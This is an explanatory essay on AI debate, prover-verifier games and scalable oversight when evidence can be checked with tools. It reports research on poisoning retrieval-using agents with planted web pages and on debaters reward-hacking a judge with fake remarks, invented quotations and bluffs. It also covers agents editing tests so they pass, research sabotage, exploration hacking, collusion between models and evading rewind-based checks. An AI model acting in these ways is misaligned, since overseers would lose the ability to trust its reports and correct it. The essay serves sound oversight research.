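A clean environment is harder to arrange when the evidence comes from the web. *DRNOISE* (2026) measures how much damage one false document can do. A model has to work out the answer to each of its 100 questions from several records. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificate and delivery records point to Brindle Components, but the researchers added a short, false trade review that names Orison Fabrication. They left all the true records in place.

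Four models that did well without the false documents lost 66 to 88 percentage points of accuracy with them. The researchers then tested several remedies on one of these models, GPT-5.4.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| True records only | 81 |
| True records and the false document | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| The same, with instructions to check summaries against records | 64 or 67, depending on the wording |
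| A true report stating the answer, as well as the false document | 63 |
| All the relevant records supplied directly, with the false document | 91 |

With the false document present, the model still found at least one true record for every question, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found a complete set of records for the answer on 16 questions, down from 45. The more specific instructions worked much better than the general one, but the researchers wrote them knowing what the trap was.

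Requiring two sources may not be enough to protect a judge from such errors. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI agents that search the web and write reports with citations. On topics such as investments and product recommendations, the agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit. In one group of 11 different questions, one agent retrieved the same video every time. In a simulation that left the live web unchanged, altering a single page influenced 38% to 51% of the reports in which a search had returned the altered text. Two debaters who search separately may therefore cite the same page, or two pages that both repeat it.

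A source can mislead a model without being malicious. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents made GPT-4o abandon 16 of 66 answers it had got right without documents. A Claude model abandoned 27 of 77. A rule to prefer the most recent document prevented all these errors, but only in an idealised test where the current document was correctly dated.

Automatic screening has similar limits. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tests a detector for planted documents. With five retrieved documents, it detected 88% of planted material and had a false-alarm rate of 13%. With 20 documents, it detected 99% but had a false-alarm rate of 85%. At that setting, an alarm was only about 1.2 times as likely for planted material as for other material, so an alarm should hardly change a judge's mind. Zhang and colleagues' agents could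 avoid altered pages by ignoring everything that users can edit, but they then wrote worse reports.

The judge can at least require dated, archived copies, so nobody can change a page during the debate. It can also ask each debater to trace a claim to the original record and explain why a second source is independent of the first. An archived copy of a false page is still false, though, and the judge may not be able to tell where an anonymous claim came from.

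### A disputed test result

One of the flawed problems in the SWE-bench Verified audit shows how these safeguards could work together. It concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value something holds. The user gave an example with an argument named "a", marked as text by the hint `str`, and asked to see something like `a : String` in the diagram.

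Suppose Alice writes a fix, and Bob argues that it doesn't work because it failed the benchmark's tests. The judge chooses the exact versions of the project, Alice's code, the test files and Python, then runs the tests on an isolated machine without internet access or the project's later history. As Bob reported, the tests fail. They raise an import error because they import a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't exist in the code.

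The judge's log also shows that Python stopped while loading the test file, before any test checked a diagram. The result therefore proves only that Alice's code has no function with that name in the expected place. The name isn't in the user's complaint, and as OpenAI points out, a correct fix doesn't need it.

Bob could reply that the project's official fix contains `get_annotation`, and an archived copy would confirm this. But the official fix and the tests come from the same code change, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the name is necessary.

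Next, the judge runs pyreverse on the user's own example. Suppose the diagram now shows `a : str`. The output is certain, but the user asked for "something like" `a : String`, so the judge has to decide whether `a : str` counts. The debaters should have agreed on this before the run, when neither knew which answer would help its side.

Alice's fix may still work only on this example. Bob can propose another input, such as an argument that has a type hint but no default value. If the diagram omits the type, Bob has a good counterexample, because the complaint is about type hints in general. If he tests a feature that the complaint doesn't cover, he repeats the mistake of checking for extra features. The fix may still be wrong even if neither Bob nor the judge finds a failure.

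If Alice's code had included `get_annotation` and passed, the same safeguards would have confirmed the pass, but they wouldn't have shown whether she guessed the name or remembered it from the official fix. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce fixes or details of problem descriptions from this benchmark, including in one case the exact code change. The origin of the fix doesn't matter if the debaters are arguing about whether it works, but if they are arguing about whether a model can repair unfamiliar software, the judge needs a new problem that the model can't have seen in training.

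### Which failures an opponent would catch

Bob could question Alice's result because he had a different view of what the program should do. Two debaters built on the same model and given the same tools may not differ in this way.

An invented run should be among the easiest failures to expose, because an opponent can run the same command and invite the judge to do the same. This check fails if the opponent also makes up a result, as some critics did when they invented program traces. In Gurram's experiment, the software often ended the run before any tool was called. Two debaters using that software could both have this problem, so the judge needs a log even when their reported results agree.

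Incomplete data are harder to detect because nothing looks wrong. Kaynar and colleagues found that in 91% of runs where a tool returned damaged or partial data, the agents repeated the call no more than once. An opponent has more reason to be suspicious because it wants to win. But if it queries the same database in the same way, it may get the same incomplete answer and treat it as confirmation. A different method, such as counting the rows or adding up the original invoices, would be a better check. A mistaken oracle causes a similar problem if both debaters and the judge rely on it.

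A debater whose program fails an overly strict test has a strong reason to expose the test, and the error message often shows where to look. If a test is too weak, the opponent has to find a case that nobody tested. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers reported weak tests more than twice as often as the agents did, which is some reason to doubt that AI reviewers will find such cases reliably. The comparison is imperfect, because the engineers were also more willing to give a task several labels and nobody rewarded the agents for winning an argument.

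Whether an opponent reports cheating depends on how the developer decides the winner. In a zero-sum debate, an opponent that can see how a program was made gains by showing the judge that it passed its tests through cheating. That incentive disappears if hidden tests decide whether the opponent was right. An opponent that correctly objects to a bad program would then lose whenever the tests wrongly accept the program, so training would teach the opponent to predict the test results instead of looking for real faults.

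Errors caused by planted sources may be the hardest for an opponent to correct. In the *DRNOISE* tests, GPT-5.4 solved 81 questions without the false documents, but gave the planted answer on 68 of them when the documents were added. If two copies erred independently, both would give the planted answer on about 57 of the 81. Two copies of one model are likely to be misled by many of the same documents, so the number could be closer to 68. A different model as opponent might not help much, because the other three strong models gave the planted answer on 73% to 98% of the questions they had solved without the false documents.

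Assigning the debaters opposite answers could help, because one of them would then have a reason to look past the false document. *DRNOISE* did not test this, but GPT-5.4 did much better when it had a report stating the true answer, and better still with all the relevant records. An opponent who had found those records could give them to the judge. This would require one of the two assigned answers to be true, and both might be false if the same models had proposed them.

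## Does checked evidence turn debate into verification?

If software can score a model's answers, a developer may not need a debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained the same model in three ways to see how much difference the reward makes.

The model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on problems like those in an American high-school mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

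In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob writes a critique before the judge votes, and his reward is the remaining share. If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model plays both parts and learns from both. In the last version, RLVR, software compares Alice's final answer with the known one and gives her 1 or 0. Since neither the debaters nor the judge have tools, this is the only reward based on a check.

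| Reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the checker. The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked, because a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy is highest and stop there.

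In the baseline, Alice learned to add fake remarks from the judge or Bob to her solutions. About 90% of her solutions had them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic in the game, Alice didn't learn these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. It rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the checker. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking.

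When the answer checker provided the reward, the model earned much more on training problems than on validation problems. This gap was much smaller when the judge provided the reward, with or without a critic. The researchers' tentative explanation is that mathematical skill is partly specific to each problem, while a trick that fools the judge may work on all of them. The smaller gap may therefore not count in the judge's favour. A developer who watched only the judge's scores on new problems would see them rise, with no sign that the model was fooling the judge.

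### When the critic fools the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. When critiques had no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. According to the team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also left Bob little room to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limits, Bob told the judge, in bold type and capitals, that Alice's solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. One version of his instructions included confirming correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that. The team is willing to accept some lying by Bob because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training.

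The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. Against this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, her reply made no difference.

Simple tools would expose some of Bob's bluffs. A text search would show that an invented quotation isn't in the text, and a calculator would show that an arithmetic error he alleges doesn't exist. Developers might then be able to relax the word limits, but nobody seems to have tried this.

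A smaller training experiment in 2026 let the critic speak last. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, the proposer's final accuracy was between the results for consultancy and for an answer checker.

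Training can still work with such a harsh judge because the method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. If the critic's attacks made the two rates equal, the proposer would learn nothing.

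This experiment used only one run of each kind. Its model had also nearly mastered the problems before training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that the researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for similar effects without training a model. For each question, it collected 50 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The group then calculated which solution would win if the proposer could choose the best of several solutions and the critic could choose the most damaging of several critiques.

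For example, suppose the judge gives an incorrect program 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Choosing by these scores alone would select the incorrect program. If the most damaging critiques lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, the correct program has the higher score.

Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems and on mathematics problems written in Lean, but raised it by about 20 points on logic puzzles. Adding a critic reversed the drops. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. The main results come from only 28 questions and don't rule out a small benefit from better critics.

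In the Google DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, by contrast, debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing among 50 solutions can only find tricks the model already uses, while training can teach it new ones that an untrained critic may not know how to answer.

### One prover and no opponent

Unlike debate, prover-verifier games have no opponent. A prover model writes a solution, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. Researchers have mainly used these games in training, to make a model's work easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that such training also makes solutions easier to check for people with limited time.

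In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried a similar exchange without any training. The prover answers a multiple-choice science question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of the answers passed unchanged, and 84.2% of those were right. Accuracy on the remaining answers was about 30 percentage points lower.

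The verifier in this exchange is another language model, so no tool confirms anything. On a harder test with weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were sometimes no more accurate than rejected ones, or less accurate. The verifier lacked the information to check even short claims.

Other protocols come with a proof that they catch false answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models that are both trying to win, with one arguing for the truth. Their protocols use one model and random spot checks.

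Suppose a model combines 10,000 human judgements into a yes-or-no answer. It first commits to all 10,000 and proves that the answer follows from them. The judge then picks some at random and asks people whether they are right. If a false answer requires more than 5% of the judgements to be false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

The method depends on that 5%. It works only for a robust computation, one whose answer stays the same when a small share of the judgements changes. Checking a 1,000-clause contract that a single bad clause can ruin isn't robust, because a liar needs only one false judgement to change the answer.

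Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes, but it doesn't help with the contract. If 101 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, the liar has to misreport 51 of 101,000 judgements, a smaller share than one in 1,000.

The judge must also stop the model from changing its account to suit each question. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge does this by saving a copy of the model's state, asking a question, then restoring the copy before asking another. The model can't adjust its answers to agree with each other because the restored copy has no record of what else the judge has asked.

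In a test that used a small image classifier in place of human judgement, the judge needed about 76 queries to check computations that made up to 67 million queries. The chance of accepting a wrong result was about one in a trillion. With simple random sampling, 76 queries give such a low error rate only if at least roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a wrong result. If 5% were enough, the judge would need about 540 queries.

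The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore. A model that uses tools can often do this by writing a file or posting on a website. The judge can restore the files on its own machine, but not the web.

### If software can check the answer

On the simplest view, developers should use a checker whenever they have one. The Google DeepMind researchers agree that anyone with the right answers would train on them directly, and their checker produced the most accurate model. With a checker, developers also avoid the word limits and the slower training.

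However, the checker covered only the final answer, which is often less than the developer wants. For example, the team's post says a coding agent should write code other people can maintain, but passing tests doesn't show that it has. An agent might also change the tests to make its code pass. The team fears that if training rewards this often enough, the model could learn a general habit of ignoring what users intended. Faulty tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, cause further errors.

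An answer checker also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The debate judge could do the same, because it had to rule only on the final answer. Rewarding only proofs that Lean accepts would avoid this problem for questions that someone can translate faithfully into Lean.

### One objection or a full debate

Some evidence suggests that a single critique is enough. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, and the Google DeepMind team found the same with its normal judge.

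If the critic gives a counterexample that the judge can run, the proposer's reply cannot change the result. Researchers have trained models this way, using a critic to challenge the model's output and an external validator to settle each challenge. They report that the outputs were more factually accurate and took fewer resources to check.

Checkable objections could also help with a problem the Google DeepMind team found. When the team trained Bob with the right answers, he learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, but he was much slower to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. If Bob could point to a failed run, the judge would have less reason to doubt him.

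A reply is still useful when a tool confirms a true but irrelevant statement, since such statements misled the weaker judge in the experiment with imaginary continents. But Arcadia Alignment found that letting the proposer answer the critic lowered accuracy on the Lean problems, although it helped on programming and logic. The proposers won more often after replying, so they may have talked the judge out of valid objections. Lean's kernel could have checked whether those proofs were valid without the debaters' arguments.

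### Choosing the check and questioning the task

Debate's defenders can argue that somebody still has to choose what to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and fails one. An organiser who checks requirements at random needs 19 checks for a 95% chance of finding the failure. If a critic who knows where the conflict is points it out, the organiser needs only one check.

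Extra checks also make it more likely that a correct schedule will be rejected by mistake. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the schedule after any failure, a correct schedule could have as little as a 68% chance of passing 19 checks.

This supports having a critic, but not necessarily a debate in which both sides speak. A critic can name the requirement, and the organiser can look it up. For robust claims, random checks may be enough without a critic.

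The case for debate is stronger when the parties disagree about what the task requires. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob, the trained critic, often complained that a problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex. The judge rarely accepted this objection, and Bob seems to have used it mainly to win votes. But it would matter if it changed the answer, and the judge couldn't use a calculator to find out which reading the problem's author intended.

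None of these experiments shows that debaters are good at settling such disagreements. They all scored debates against known answers, so they left out most questions about what the task should have been. Debate may be the best available method for those questions, but that is still a conjecture.

### A demanding judge and an opponent

Bowman considered two safeguards partly redundant: the judge's refusal to decide without a fully satisfactory case, and the presence of an opponent. He admitted that a careful enough judge could in theory manage without the opponent, but only if human reasoning were almost infallible.

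The New York University experiments support his caution. After months of practice, human judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. Having an opponent also saved work, since debates were 68% as long as consultancies.

An opponent adds less protection against false claims when it misses the same ones as the judge. Suppose a careful judge alone would accept 10% of false claims, and an opponent fails to expose 20% of them. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 2% of false claims. If the judge is fooled only by claims that the opponent also misses, the figure stays at 10%. A tool can make the judge less dependent on the opponent for facts, but both may still overlook the same bad assumption.

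Bowman's demanding judge is harder to use in training because debaters learn little when the judge refuses to decide. The Google DeepMind team reports that early experiments that allowed draws did no better than the baseline. A judge that required tool-confirmed evidence would leave even more debates undecided, because many true claims are hard to check with a tool. This may be acceptable when a person needs one reliable answer, but less so when a developer needs millions of rewards for training.

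### Is this change safe to deploy?

An invented example shows how these roles fit together. An online shop handles two million card payments a month, and about 3,000 of them fail because the payment provider takes more than five seconds to reply. Alice has written a change that resends a payment if the provider hasn't replied within five seconds. She says it is safe to deploy, but Bob says it could charge customers twice.

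The judge first runs the shop's tests, and they all pass. Bob then asks for a run with a simulated provider that charges the card but takes six seconds to reply. The program sends a second request, and the provider charges the card again.

Alice finds a page in the provider's manual stating that the provider ignores repeated requests. The judge retrieves the page and confirms the wording, but Bob points to the next sentence, which limits the rule to requests with the same payment number. In the judge's log, Alice's program creates a new number each time, so the rule doesn't protect it.

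Alice replies that the problem is rare. The shop's records show that the provider had charged the card in only 40 of last month's 3,000 slow payments. Her change would have saved up to 2,960 sales.

| Question | What tools confirm | What the debaters still have to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change pass the tests? | It passes all of them | Whether the tests cover slow payments |
| Can it charge a customer twice? | It does so in Bob's run | Whether it has other faults that Bob didn't find |
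| How often would this happen? | The records contain 40 such cases in a month | Whether a busy holiday month would be different |
| Can the shop reverse the change? | A trial run restores the old version in three minutes | Whether staff would notice the problem in time |
| Is the change safe to deploy? | Nothing directly | Whether 40 double charges are an acceptable price for 2,960 sales |

A developer who relied only on the tests would have approved the change, while one who stopped at Bob's successful run would have rejected it without learning how rare the fault is. The judge's verdict now depends on what "safe" means. If the shop's policy is never to charge anyone twice, Bob's run is enough to reject the change and Alice's figures are irrelevant. If the shop accepts small, refundable errors, the figures matter a great deal. The shop should set its policy before the debate, because no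 tool can choose it and the debaters shouldn't.

Alice could also fix the program so that it reuses the payment number. Repeating Bob's run would then show a single charge. She could give a formal proof that covers every possible delay, but it would have to assume that the provider follows its manual.

### What the debate safety case would gain

Developers may want to rely on debate for a whole system, not just for one decision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what developers would have to show to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In this sketch, the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

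The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. They keep training the agent through debate while it is in use. The safety case depends on four claims, and tool-checked evidence would support some of them much more than others.

| Claim | What tool-confirmed evidence could add | What it would leave open |
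|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Very little | Whether the agent avoids strong arguments during training |
| An agent that debates this well is nearly always right | Fewer factual mistakes by the judge | Flaws that neither debater can find |
| Its error rate stays low during use | Automatic checks on some of its work | Errors in new kinds of work that the checks don't cover |
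| The company can tolerate the remaining errors | Reruns that expose faked results | Serious harm from a single error |

Checked evidence would help the second claim most. The safety case assumes that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, are reliable enough where a debate ends. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts to establish, and mention giving people the right tools as one way to make those judgements more reliable. If a dispute ends in a calculation or a program run, the judge can repeat it instead of relying on an impression.

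Developers could also measure how often judges are wrong by testing them on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. But judges who do well on those problems may do worse on questions about research plans. The authors list this among the ways their argument could fail.

Repeating the agent's experiments would make some kinds of sabotage harder, because a rerun exposes invented results. But if the agent chooses a misleading experiment and reports the result accurately, the rerun will confirm that result, and a debater would still have to explain why the experiment doesn't support the conclusion.

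The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them, or 10, are bad. If tools reduce the rate to 0.02%, only two are bad. That is too few for sabotage that takes five bad actions, but enough for sabotage that takes one. The safety case therefore applies only where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

Better evidence also doesn't help when debaters withhold arguments. A model might engage in what researchers call exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding some successful strategies in training so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, Bob might notice a fault in Alice's program and keep quiet. Nobody would then ask for the run that reveals the fault, even though the judge's tools work. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. The Google DeepMind team also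 warns that two already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge.

The safety case also relies on prover-estimator debate to handle flaws that neither debater can find. This protocol works only for stable arguments, and confirming individual facts with a tool doesn't make an argument stable. The protocol's incentives may also fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to use the protocol on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.
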